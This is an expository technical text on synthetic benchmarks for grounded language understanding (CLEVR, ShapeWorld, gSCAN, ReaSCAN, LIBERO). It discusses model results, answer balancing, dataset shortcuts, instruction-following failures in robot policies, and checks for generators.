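| 6 | Check that exactly one object is left | large cube |
| 7 | Read its colour | brown |

The generator would reject this question if the scene had two cylinders, because step 3 would fail, or only one cube, because "behind the cylinder" would be unnecessary. Most random combinations of words fail one of these checks, so the generator searches step by step and abandons a combination as soon as the scene rules it out. For instance, it drops a question about spheres if the scene has none. It also balances the answers within each family, so that guessing from the wording succeeds less often.

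In the example, both cubes are brown, so a model that ignored "behind the cylinder" and named the colour of any cube would be right. Johnson and colleagues detect such cases by removing parts of the program and running the rest again. The shortest version that still gives "brown" is "What color is the cube?", with four operations instead of seven. They call the number of operations in this shortest version the question's effective size. In their tests, accuracy on questions about an object's attributes fell as effective size grew, but not as actual size grew.

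### CLEVR results by question type

The next table combines the first results on CLEVR with those of two later models. Most of the numbers come from *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017), and the FiLM column comes from *DDRprog* (Suarez, Johnson and Li, 2018). The "no attention" model combines the whole picture with the question, while the "attention" model gives more weight to some regions of the picture. For the human scores, Johnson and colleagues took the majority answer of three paid workers to each of 5,500 questions.

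| Question type | Example | Blind | No attention | Attention | Relation network | FiLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "Are there any cubes to the right of the red thing?" | 61.1 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 96.6 |
| Counting | "How many red cubes are there?" | 41.7 | 43.7 | 52.2 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 86.7 |
| Comparing numbers | "Are there fewer cubes than red things?" | 69.8 | 67.1 | 73.5 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 86.5 |
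| Naming an attribute | "What color is the thing right of the red sphere?" | 36.8 | 49.3 | 85.3 | 97.9 | 99.2 | 95.0 |
| Comparing attributes | "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?" | 51.8 | 53.0 | 52.3 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 96.0 |
| All questions | | 46.8 | 52.3 | 68.5 | 95.5 | 97.6 | 92.6 |

The attention model named an attribute correctly 85.3% of the time but did no better than guessing when it had to compare the attributes of two objects. Johnson and colleagues suggested that it could not keep one object in memory while attending to another. Consistent with this explanation, the model scored 92% on attribute questions that require following a single chain of two spatial relations, but 74% on questions that require following two separate branches and combining them with "and".

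Later work weakened this explanation. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, replaced the last step of the attention model, a simple weighted sum, with a small network. This raised accuracy on attribute comparisons from 52.3% to about 71%. Santoro and colleagues adjusted the training settings, trained the image network together with the rest of the model, and got 75.4%. The original low score therefore came from one version of the model rather than from attention itself.

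The generator's programs also helped show how the models handled spatial words. If the front half of a picture contains only one purple cube, a model can answer a question about the material of "a purple cube that is in front of the yellow metal sphere" without looking for the sphere. To identify such questions, Johnson and colleagues changed the program's spatial operations so that "in front" meant the front half of the picture, then checked whether the answer stayed the same. When they left these questions out, the attention model did significantly worse at naming attributes, and no model beat the blind one at counting. The models had apparently learned "in front" as a region of the picture rather than a relation between two objects.

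### How CLEVR was solved

Within about half a year, models passed the human score on CLEVR's generated questions. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues published the first in May 2017. In their model, one network turns the question into a program like the one in the table of steps. The system then builds a second network, with one small module for each operation in the program, and runs it on the picture. The model reached 96.9% with the correct programs for all 700,000 training questions, 95.4% with 18,000 programs and 88.6% with 9,000.

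These programs are an extra kind of supervision that only a generator can provide cheaply, but they turned out not to be necessary. A month later, Santoro and colleagues reached 95.5% with a relation network, which learns from pictures, questions and answers alone. It divides the picture into a grid of cells and computes

*a* = *f*(Σ *g*(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ, *q*))

where *q* is the question, *o*ᵢ and *o*ⱼ are two cells, and the sum runs over all pairs of cells. The same small network *g* processes every pair, and a second network *f* turns the total into the answer *a*. The designers wanted the model to compare objects from the start, without having to learn separately how to do it for each pair of positions.

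FiLM, a model by Ethan Perez and colleagues, reached 97.6%, also without programs. It uses the question to calculate a scale and an offset for each feature of the picture, then multiplies the feature by the scale and adds the offset. It repeats this in four successive stages. In March 2018, Suarez and colleagues described CLEVR as effectively solved both with and without programs. Their own model, which used programs, scored 98.3%.

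The paid workers correctly answered only 79% of the questions about whether two groups had the same number of objects, probably because counting up to ten objects twice is tedious. A model's higher score on these questions therefore doesn't show that it has better vision or a better understanding of English than people.

### The same model on ShapeWorld

FiLM's score on CLEVR suggests that it understands spatial relations, numbers and comparisons. *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?* (2018) tested this with ShapeWorld captions. Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake trained a separate copy of FiLM from scratch on 500,000 examples of each kind of caption, then measured its accuracy on new examples with the same settings.

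| Kind of caption | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "There is a red square" | 100.0 |
| Two statements joined by a logical word | "There is a cyan square or a circle is green" | 99.9 |
| Numbers | "At least two shapes are green" | 99.6 |
| Quantifiers | "More than half the pentagons are red" | 97.7 |
| Spatial relations, only two objects in the scene | "A square is above a circle" | 85.1 |
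| Relations, more objects in the scene | "A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape" | 50.6 |
| One of two similar objects | "The left circle is blue" | 52.9 |
| Superlatives | "The lowermost yellow shape is a circle" | 50.8 |

The model learned four kinds of caption almost perfectly but learned nothing about most relational captions, even when the team used only spatial relations. The results also depended on details that matter little on CLEVR. FiLM reached only 65–70% on existence captions with an image network pretrained on photographs, although such networks work well on CLEVR. When objects could overlap by up to a quarter of their area, the model still learned existence captions but stayed near chance on captions about numbers.

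FiLM failed on relations because of how it was trained. It reached about 95% on relational captions when trained on the two-object scenes first and then on the larger ones, and also when trained on an equal mix of the two from the start. But when simple captions made up 45% or 60% of the mix instead of half, the model stayed at chance. Training on simple scenes first was much more reliable, and it worked even for captions with negated relations, where mixing had failed.

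Kuhnle and colleagues suspect that CLEVR's easy questions help models learn the hard ones, which would explain why FiLM handled relations there. Their results also limit what we can conclude from a chance-level score after training from scratch, because the same network, with the same number of parameters, could learn the task after a different start. A score of 50% shows that one training procedure failed, and further experiments are needed to tell whether the network's design is at fault.

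In a thesis, Kuhnle compared five designs with uniform training settings and a newer version of ShapeWorld. This time FiLM reached 77% on spatial captions with two object descriptions, without first training on simpler scenes, but it did worse on quantifiers than in the earlier study. Kuhnle attributes the differences to the changed settings and data, and advises readers to compare scores only within one set of experiments.

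In that set, the relation network came second on spatial captions, with 74%, while the other three designs did little or no better than a simple baseline. The relation network and FiLM both attach a map of coordinates to the picture, which tells the model where each cell is. When Kuhnle gave this map to another design, one that examines each cell on its own, it matched the relation network. The relation network did much worse without the map. Its method of comparing pairs of cells made no measurable difference on these captions. FiLM did just as well with or without the map, because its layers combine neighbouring cells and can work out relative positions that way.

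On the same hardware, most models took two to three hours to complete 100,000 training steps on ShapeWorld and 19 to 26 hours or more on CLEVR.

### How a model decides whether "most" is true

A high score shows that a model gives the right answers, but not how it arrives at them. Kuhnle and Copestake (2018), in *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, borrowed a method from psychology to investigate this. If a picture has three green squares and two red ones, there are at least two ways to check whether most of the squares are green. One is to estimate both numbers and compare them. Another is to pair each green square with a red one until one colour runs out, and see which colour is left over. Both give the same answer, but estimating gets harder as the two numbers get closer, while pairing gets harder when the two colours are far apart in the picture.

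Kuhnle and Copestake trained FiLM on ordinary ShapeWorld captions with many kinds of quantifiers and numbers, and it reached 98.9%. They then tested it on specially generated scenes with two kinds of object, such as red squares and blue squares, and captions that begin "More than half" or "Less than half", which ShapeWorld produces in place of "most". They varied the ratio between the two kinds from 1:2 to 7:8 and placed the objects at random, in side-by-side pairs of different kinds, or with the two kinds on opposite sides of the picture. The table gives scores in percent, each from 1,024 examples.

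| Layout | 1:2 | 2:3 | 3:4 | 4:5 | 5:6 | 6:7 | 7:8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 99 | 97 | 94 | 91 | 88 | 85 |
| Paired | 99 | 99 | 96 | 93 | 90 | 88 | 82 |
| Separated | 100 | 99 | 92 | 90 | 81 | 77 | 72 |

Accuracy falls steadily as the numbers get closer. Weber's law predicts this pattern when people and many animals estimate quantities without counting, since their ability to tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio between them. Psychologists summarise this ability with the Weber fraction, the ratio at which someone is right 75% of the time. For adults, it is often about 1.14, or eight objects against seven. For FiLM, it was about 1.11 with the random and paired layouts and 1.16 with the separated one.

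Kuhnle and Copestake conclude that FiLM had learned to estimate numbers. A model that counted exactly would not get gradually worse in this way, and a model that used pairing should have done best with the paired layout, which was no easier than the random one. They also consider the simpler explanation that FiLM had rarely seen nearly balanced scenes in training, but argue that this would have caused a more sudden drop in accuracy.

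The layout results fit less well. Object positions should not affect a model that only estimates numbers, yet separating the two kinds lowered the score by 13 points at a ratio of 7:8. With 1,024 examples, chance explains differences of only about three or four points between two scores. A second copy, which Kuhnle and Copestake trained only on captions with "half", showed a different pattern at this ratio, scoring 87% on the random layout, 79% on the paired one and 80% on the separated one. With one copy per training set, either the captions or random variation in training could have caused this difference.

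The similarity to the human Weber fraction may be a coincidence. The study tested only one network design, and the precision of a network's estimates probably depends on its size and training scenes. There is stronger evidence that accuracy falls as the ratios get closer, since this happened with both copies in every layout.

Kuhnle and Copestake also checked whether the model was comparing coloured areas instead of numbers. This shortcut would usually work when all objects are of similar size, because the more numerous kind then covers more of the picture. In half of the tests, they made the more numerous objects smaller, so that both kinds covered the same area on average. Accuracy for the copy in the table fell by at most four points in any cell, so area was not its main cue.

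### Checking captions that a model writes

Researchers can also use the same scene records to test models that produce language. In image captioning, a model writes a sentence about a picture, and researchers usually score the sentence by its similarity to captions that people wrote for the same picture. BLEU and SPICE both score captions this way, without using the picture itself. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts shared sequences of words, while SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that a program extracts from the sentences.

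*Going Beneath the Surface* (Xie, Sherborne and colleagues, 2020) uses a ShapeWorld scene to illustrate the problem. "A blue triangle is to the left of a semicircle" is true of the picture and "A semicircle is to the left of a triangle" is false, although the two captions share most of their words. The paper's method reverses ShapeWorld's process. The English Resource Grammar parses the model's sentence into a graph. The program converts the graph into a logical formula and checks that against the scene record. The model's truthfulness score is the share of its sentences that pass.

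A model could get a perfect score by always writing "There is a shape". Xie and colleagues therefore also measure diversity, which is the number of different sentence patterns in the model's captions divided by the number in the generator's captions for the same pictures.

They trained two captioning models of the time on about 200,000 examples of each kind of caption. The better one soon wrote only grammatical sentences. Its captions about which objects exist were eventually almost all true, even in scenes with several objects, but fewer than 60% of its captions about spatial relations in such scenes were true. The figure was 50% for captions with exact numbers, such as "Exactly four shapes are crosses", and 46% for captions with proportions, such as "A third of the shapes are blue squares". These scores overstate the model's ability, because it was free to describe whichever shapes were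 easiest to count.

BLEU missed most of this. It gave similar scores to the model's captions about existence and about spatial relations in scenes with several objects, although far fewer of the spatial ones were true. The captions use only four spatial phrases and each picture had ten reference captions, so a wrong phrase often matched a reference by chance. SPICE penalised each caption for leaving out details that appeared in any of the ten references, so in scenes with a single object its scores fell during training even though almost all the captions stayed true.

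The truth check requires a complete record of the scene and a grammar that can parse any caption the model writes. ShapeWorld has the record, and its grammar can parse the models' captions because it also generated the captions they were trained on. For photographs with unrestricted captions, researchers would again depend on people to record what is in each picture.

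## Removing shortcuts, and the shortcuts that generators add

A shortcut can arise whenever the right answer is statistically linked to something other than the ability under test. In the simplest case, one answer is more common than the others. In another, certain words tend to occur with certain scenes. A generator can produce both problems even if it samples every scene at random.

### How a guesser beats chance

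Suppose a program places five objects in each scene and picks one of four colours and one of four shapes for each object at random. Half of its questions name only a colour, and the other half name a colour and a shape.

| Question | Chance that one object fits | Chance that the answer is "yes" | Best guess | Accuracy of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a red thing?" | 1/4 | 1 − (3/4)⁵ = 76% | yes | 76% |
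| "Is there a red square?" | 1/16 | 1 − (15/16)⁵ = 28% | no | 72% |

A guesser that never sees a scene can be right 74% of the time by answering "yes" to short questions and "no" to long ones, even though only 52% of the answers in the whole dataset are "yes".

The usual remedy is rejection sampling. The program draws a scene and a question, computes the answer, and discards some of the examples whose answer is too common. Here it would keep every "no" and 31% of the "yes" answers to the colour questions, and every "yes" and 38% of the "no" answers to the longer questions. The guesser's accuracy then drops to 50%. The program has to do this separately for each kind of question. If it pooled them, 52% of the answers would be "yes", so it would discard almost nothing and the guesser's accuracy would stay at 74%.

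CLEVR's balancing within question families worked for questions about attributes. Johnson and colleagues' blind model scored about 50% on size, 12.5% on colour, 50% on material and 33.3% on shape, the same as random guessing.

On existence questions, however, the blind model beat chance. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because a single family can contain both "red cube" and "large red cube", and the longer description is more likely to match nothing. Counting questions were harder to balance because they refer to subsets of small scenes, so large numbers are rare. The program could only push the answers towards an even spread. The blind model scored 61% on existence and 42% on counting, compared with 50% and 35% for a simpler baseline that gives the most common answer for each question type. Training a blind model therefore revealed regularities that a tally of answers would not have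 shown.

### Distractors that make every word matter

Instructions, like CLEVR's questions, need to be checked for unnecessary phrases. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, in which an agent on a small grid receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously" and must produce the whole series of moves. Objects come in four colours, three shapes and four sizes.

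A circle of size 2 is small next to one of size 4 and big next to one of size 1. So whenever a command contains a size word, the program adds an object of a different size for comparison, such as a larger square for "the small square".

Under this rule, when a command gives size, colour and shape, the scene has exactly two objects of the right colour and shape, so a model that understands everything except "small" can still guess and be right half the time. In a test with circles of a size never described as "small" in the training commands, the baseline model scored 53% on commands that also named the colour. Ruis and colleagues concluded that it was choosing between the two circles at random.

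### What was wrong with gSCAN

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) found in *ReaSCAN* that a model could ignore much of each gSCAN command. Word order makes no difference, because every command has a verb, one description of an object and sometimes an adverb. For example, a reader can still work out what to do if the words in "walk to the red square cautiously" are shuffled.

Many descriptions also contain more information than the agent needs. One gSCAN test keeps the phrase "yellow square" out of training to check whether a model can combine the two familiar words. Wu and colleagues found that a model needs both words in only 62.7% of the test examples. The colour alone is enough in 25.2%, the shape alone in 10.6%, and either one in 1.4%.

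These figures follow almost exactly from the way gSCAN picks its distractors. The program lists every combination of colour and shape that the command does not mention and places about half of them. For "the yellow square" there are 11 such combinations, and it places five.

- The chance that none of the five is a square is 56/462, or 12%.
- The chance that none is yellow is 126/462, or 27%.
- The chance that none is either is 6/462, or 1%.

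Both words therefore matter in about 62% of the scenes. By the same calculation, a model that ignored "yellow" and picked a square at random would be right 48% of the time.

The number of distractors also depends on the command. According to Ruis and colleagues' figures, an agent that walks to a random object finds "the square" half the time, "the red square" one time in six and "the small red square" one time in twelve. Short commands are therefore easier even for an agent that doesn't understand them, so comparing results on short and long commands mixes this effect with any difference in understanding.

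### How ReaSCAN repairs it

In ReaSCAN, Wu and colleagues kept the grid and the verbs but added relative clauses, so an agent may have to find the object "that is in the same column as a blue cylinder and in the same row as a small red circle". The program then chooses distractors that an agent would pick if it made particular mistakes.

| Type of distractor | How the program makes it | Mistake that it exposes |
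|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Changes one attribute in the command, such as "cylinder" to "circle", and adds objects that would make something else the target | Misreading a size, colour or shape |
| Word order | Swaps attributes between two descriptions, giving "small blue circle" and "red cylinder" | Treating the command as an unordered list of words |
| Relation | Adds objects that satisfy only one of the two clauses | Skipping a clause |
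| Random | Picks a size, colour and shape at random when another method does not apply | No particular mistake |

With so many near misses, a second object might fit the whole command. To prevent this, the program turns the scene into a graph, with a node for each object and labelled links for relations such as "same row". It turns the command into a smaller graph and keeps the scene only if the smaller graph matches a single target in the larger one.

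Wu and colleagues trained two models from scratch on each kind of command. The sequence model reads the grid with a standard image network. The graph model, then the best on gSCAN, passes information between objects. The table gives the percentage of test commands for which each model produced the entire series of moves correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Commands | Sequence model | Graph model |
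|---|---|---|
| No relative clause | 93.6 | 97.9 |
| One relative clause | 61.3 | 97.2 |
| Two relative clauses | 52.8 | 96.9 |
| Two relative clauses, random distractors only | 89.8 | 98.0 |

The last two rows use the same kind of command, but the sequence model scored 37 points higher with random distractors than with chosen ones. From the random scenes alone, it would seem to handle two relative clauses almost as well as none. Its score with chosen distractors varied a lot between runs, but the standard deviation of 14.6 points is much smaller than the gap.

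The graph model lost only about one point, which is good evidence that it had learned to use the clauses. Wu and colleagues describe ReaSCAN as much harder than gSCAN for both models, but for the graph model this is true only of tests with combinations or sentence structures absent from its training data.

The lowest baseline, which produces random moves, scored about 0.1%. This is a weak control because a model can learn to walk to some object in the scene without understanding the command. A model trained on the scenes without the commands would have been a more realistic baseline.

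ReaSCAN has regularities of its own, which Wu and colleagues list. The word "box" occurs only after "inside of". Relations such as "in the same shape as" are rare, because the program rejects commands that a speaker would phrase more simply. The agent always starts facing east. A complete set of distractors for a two-clause command could require more than 600 objects, but the grid has only 36 cells. The program therefore samples the distractors, and only about 60% of two-clause examples contain an attribute distractor.

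### Systems that ignore the language

The blind model that followed 64% of the SAIL directions received the words but not the maze. The opposite control gives a model the scene without the words. It matters most when each scene comes with only one task, a flaw in many tests of robots in simulators.

The robots' controllers are vision-language-action models, or policies, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot arm movements. Developers often compare them on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects and goals as the training tasks, and differ only slightly in starting positions.

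LIBERO has four commonly used suites of ten tasks each. As *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) explains, the Spatial suite varies the layout, the Object suite varies the objects, and the Long suite combines several changes in longer tasks. The Goal suite keeps the objects and layout fixed and changes only what the robot has to do. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three policies on all four suites, with the instruction and with images only. The table shows their success rates in percent.

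| Policy | Input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Images and instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Images only | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | Images and instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | Images only | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | Images and instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
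| π0.5 | Images only | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT did equally well on the Object suite with and without the instruction. On the Goal suite, it fell to 10% without the instruction, the score a policy would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) states the general rule that if a scene has *k* equally frequent tasks, a policy that ignores the language can succeed at most 1/*k* of the time.

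In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed LIBERO in seven ways. Rewriting the instructions caused the second-smallest average drop in success, 25.3 points, which could mean that the policies understood the new wording or that they mostly ignored the instructions. To find out which, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. They reported a significant loss only on the Long suite, which is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' result for Goal.

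Scrambled instructions gave similar results. When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm still picked up the salad dressing in nearly the same way. It also reached for the usual spot after they removed the bottle. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and π0 still succeeded on 43.4% of the Object tasks. π0 managed 26.8% in Fang and colleagues' test with no instruction, so the result depends partly on how the experimenter removes the language.

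A drop in success is also ambiguous. Without an instruction, π0's success fell far more than the other two policies' did, perhaps because π0 relied on the words, or perhaps because an empty instruction was unlike anything in its training.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

A clearer test gives the policy a different instruction that it could carry out in the same scene, to see whether the robot does the new task or the old one. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 such tasks for LIBERO scenes. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction to name another object in view, both in LIBERO's Object suite and on real robots. Two of the four policies they tested, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, also learn to predict future images.

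| Test | Policy | Completed the new task (%) | Completed the original task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, simulator | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| | π0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| | π0.5 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulator | π0.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| | FastWAM | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| | LingBot-VA | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues, real robots | π0.5 | 5.8 | 74.2 |
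| | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3 | 90.8 |

Hou and Zhao broke down the failures by which part of the instruction they changed. π0.5 had a success rate of 93.8% on the original tasks and 21.4% on 59 new tasks in the same scenes. The rate was 29.3% when they named a different object to move, but π0.5 failed all 260 trials in which they changed only the destination.

When Fang and colleagues removed the original task's object but kept the new instruction, average success across the three policies rose from 20% to 40%. The arm had failed partly because the familiar object drew it away from the right one, not simply because the new tasks were too difficult.

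The instructions affected the policies' movements but rarely determined which object they reached for. When Jiang and colleagues used random sentences as instructions, π0.5's success at the original Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. The researchers could also identify the named object from the policy's internal activity while the arm was reaching for a different one. A scrambled instruction can therefore show that language has some influence, but testing whether the robot follows instructions requires a different valid one.

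Policies could mostly fit LIBERO's training data without using the instructions, so these failures may not be permanent. Adding more tasks for the same scenes has had mixed results. When Hou and Zhao added a single new task, π0.5's success on it rose from 3.75% to 90%, which they attributed to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original task gave a 28% success rate on the new tasks, but training on the same five with all 40 original tasks gave only 4%.

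Fang and colleagues used the control without language as a partial remedy. At each step they compute one action with the instruction, *a*₁, and another without it, *a*₀. The robot then carries out

*a* = *a*₀ + ω(*a*₁ − *a*₀)

Setting ω above 1 exaggerates the instruction's effect. When a separately trained policy supplied *a*₀, π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%.

Newer tests include a choice of goals in every scene. In *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), each scene has at least two goals that the robot could achieve, only one of which matches the instruction. In one group of tasks, the target is among five objects of other categories. In another, it is beside two objects of the same category that differ in colour, size, shape or material. The test scores reaching the named object separately from lifting it, so a clumsy grasp does not count as a failure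 to understand. After training on such scenes, π0.5 did nearly as well with unfamiliar object categories as with familiar ones. *CogACT2* (2026) includes 23 tasks based on a similar principle, such as either pressing or lifting the same stapler.

Better policies also seem to follow instructions more reliably. In the demonstrations described in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), an arm already moving towards one object turned to another when the instruction changed, whereas earlier and weaker versions of the policy had often kept moving towards the first.

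### Checking a generator before trusting it

Most of these problems are easy to find before training a large model, because the generator records every scene completely. A developer can run five checks.

1. Recompute every answer from the scene record with a separate program. Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, did this for 9,000 generated questions about shapes on a grid and found no mismatches. This check catches wrong answers but not shortcuts.
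2. Count the answers separately for each type of sentence and each sentence length, and work out the chance score for each. In gSCAN, chance ranges from one in two to one in twelve.
3. Delete each adjective or clause in turn, run the shortened sentence on the scene record, and count how often the answer stays the same. This would have shown that more than a third of the "yellow square" examples need only one of the two words.
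4. Train one copy of the model without the scene, one without the sentence and one on sentences with shuffled words. Each should have as many training examples as the full model, since a weak baseline may miss a shortcut that a stronger model will find.
5. Write several sentences for the same scene that require different answers, and check that the model's answer changes when the sentence does.

If a regularity is too difficult to remove, the developer can publish baseline scores for each type of sentence. For example, a score of 52% on CLEVR's counting questions is far above the 9% expected from random guessing among the numbers from zero to ten, but only about 10 points above the blind model's 41.7%.

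## Testing new combinations of familiar words

Someone who knows what "walk cautiously" and "ride a bike" mean can understand "ride a bike cautiously" the first time they hear it. This ability to correctly understand new combinations of familiar parts is called systematic generalization. The precautions against shortcuts ensure that a model needs every word of a sentence, but they don't show whether it can combine words in new ways. To test that, researchers keep certain pairings of familiar words or properties, called held-out combinations, out of the training data and use them only for testing.

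A clean test requires control of both the training data and the test data. The combination being tested must be absent from training, but each of its words must be common there, in the same kinds of sentence and scene. Fixed datasets rarely meet both conditions. The VQA model that failed on green safety cones had seen green things and cones separately, but photographs of green cones may also be unusual in other ways. A generator can produce both sets with the same program, so they differ only in the held-out combination. The experimenter can also search every scene record and sentence to confirm that the training data doesn't contain the combination.

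Some combinations are newer than others.

Some combinations are less familiar to a system than others. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) gives the example of a system that understands "Mathilde knows Sigurd" without ever having seen the name "Mathilde" as the subject of a sentence. Such a system generalizes in the strong sense. The sentence is much easier to understand if the system has already seen "Mathilde" as the subject of other sentences.

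Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's SCAN (2018) tests new combinations with text alone. A model learns to translate commands such as "walk twice" into lists of actions. It sees "jump" only on its own during training and must then translate "jump twice". SCAN has no scene, so each command always has the same answer. The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) cites an argument that simple modelling tricks are enough for a good score. One successful method treats the verbs as interchangeable, so that replacing "walk" with "jump" in a command replaces the corresponding action in the answer. This does not work if changing a word can also change which object the agent should go to.

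### Commands in a grid world

Ruis and colleagues added a scene to SCAN by building gSCAN (grounded SCAN), which uses a grid world of 6 by 6 cells. The model receives the properties of each cell as a table of numbers, not as a picture. The verbs are "walk to", "push" and "pull", and the model answers with a series of actions chosen from walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right.

The adverbs change the whole series.

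| Adverb | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| cautiously | Looks left and right before each step, using four turns |
| while spinning | Makes a full turn to the left at each step |
| hesitantly | Stays in place for a moment after each step |
| while zigzagging | Alternates between horizontal and vertical steps on a diagonal route |

An agent that pushes or pulls an object must move it as far as it will go. Objects of sizes 3 and 4 are heavy and need two pushes for each cell. A correct answer to "push a small square hesitantly" might be "turn left, walk, stay, walk, stay, push, stay". An answer counts as correct only if every action is right.

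Most of the tests share one training set of 367,933 examples, and each test differs from that set in one respect, so a researcher can train a model once and measure several kinds of generalization separately.

### The circle that was never "small"

One test concerns the word "small". The program removes from the training data every example in which the command contains "small" and the target is a circle of size 2. In training, "the small circle" therefore always has size 1 or size 3. A circle of size 2 is still the target 29,966 times, in commands that use phrases such as "the green circle", or "the big circle" if the other circle is of size 1.

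Suppose a test scene contains red circles of sizes 2 and 3, and the command is "walk to the small red circle". A model that compares the two circles will correctly go to the one of size 2. A model that has memorised which sizes go with "small" will go to the one of size 3, because in the training commands "small" referred to circles of size 3 but never to circles of size 2. A model that ignores "small" will be right about half the time.

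Ruis and colleagues' baseline scored 35.02% on this test. It scored about 50% when the command also named the colour, which is what a model that ignores "small" would score. The baseline uses one network to read the command, another to read the grid, and a third to produce the actions while giving some words and cells more weight than others. When it answered wrongly, it gave the most weight to the correct circle only 4% of the time, so most of its mistakes were in choosing the circle rather than in reaching it.

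### Results on the nine tests

The next table compares this baseline with a transformer from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which was trained on the same data. Scores are percentages of commands carried out exactly, with the standard deviation across training runs (three for the baseline, five for the transformer).

| Test | Kept out of the training data | Baseline | Transformer |
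|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 97.69 ± 0.22 | 99.95 ± 0.02 |
| Yellow squares | Commands that name a yellow square by its colour | 54.96 ± 39.39 | 99.90 ± 0.06 |
| Red squares | Red squares as targets | 23.51 ± 21.82 | 99.25 ± 0.91 |
| South-west | Targets to the south-west of the agent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Relative size | "Small" for circles of size 2 | 35.02 ± 2.35 | 99.02 ± 1.16 |
| Heavy squares | Pushing squares of size 3 | 92.52 ± 6.75 | 99.98 ± 0.01 |
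| Cautiously | All but one example with "cautiously" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pull while spinning | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.70 ± 4.59 | 22.16 ± 0.01 |
| Longer routes | Answers of more than 15 actions | 2.10 ± 0.05 | not tested |

The baseline did well on only one kind of new combination. In training, it had pulled squares of size 3 and pushed circles and cylinders of that size, but it had never pushed a square of size 3. When tested on this, it correctly used two pushes per cell. On longer routes, it was right 19% of the time when the answer had 16 actions, one more than the longest in training, and less than 1% of the time when the answer had 18 or more. Increasing the number of training examples of "cautiously" from one to 50 raised its score on the test of that word to only 4.63%.

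The result for yellow squares is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 39 points, which means that the best and worst differed by at least 68 points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from training, since the test has 18,718 examples and the choice of examples adds an error of less than half a point. The same three copies differed by only a fraction of a point on the random test, so those scores did not show which copy had learned to combine "yellow" with "square". The average is a poor estimate of how the next run will score. Even a high score would not prove that a model can combine the words, since Wu and colleagues found that more than a third of these examples need only one of them.

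When the command referred to "the red square", the baseline succeeded 8.48% of the time, while an agent that walks to a random object would succeed 16.67% of the time. Red squares had appeared in training only as background objects, and the baseline seems to have learned to avoid them.

Ruis and colleagues also enlarged the training data with GECA, a method that swaps phrases occurring in similar contexts. For example, it produces "the wug danced" from "the cat sang", "the wug sang" and "the cat danced". This raised the score on red squares to 78.77%, because swapping shapes produces commands about red squares. But it reduced the score on the random test to 87.60%, probably because verbs and adverbs in gSCAN are not interchangeable.

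### The transformer finds the object but not the actions

Qiu and colleagues' transformer has one stream for the command and another for the grid, and each stream uses information from the other at every stage. In the earlier models, attention ran only from the command to the grid. Removing the exchange between the streams lowered the score on the random test only from 99.95% to 96.69%, but lowered it from 99.90% to 31.42% on yellow squares and from 99.02% to 43.19% on relative size. FiLM and the relation network, which had nearly solved CLEVR, scored only 32% and 42% on relative size.

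The transformer's near-perfect scores may be somewhat optimistic. In *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) trained ten copies of their own version of it, which averaged 94% on yellow squares, 89% on red squares and 93% on relative size, with standard deviations of 11 to 13 points. The transformer also needs a large share of gSCAN's examples for training.

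Qiu and colleagues compared the agent's final position with the target's on the three tests the model failed. On "cautiously", the agent ended in the right place 97.9% of the time but never produced the right sequence of actions. On "pull while spinning", it ended in the right place 88.2% of the time but got the actions right only 22.2% of the time. The model had usually connected the description to the right object, so visual grounding didn't cause most of the errors. "While spinning" means the same thing in every scene, but the model had difficulty combining its meaning with that of "pull". SCAN tests the same skill without any scene.

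The score on "pull while spinning" may be above zero only because some of these commands need no pulling. If the object has no room to move, the agent only has to walk to it while spinning, which it was trained to do.

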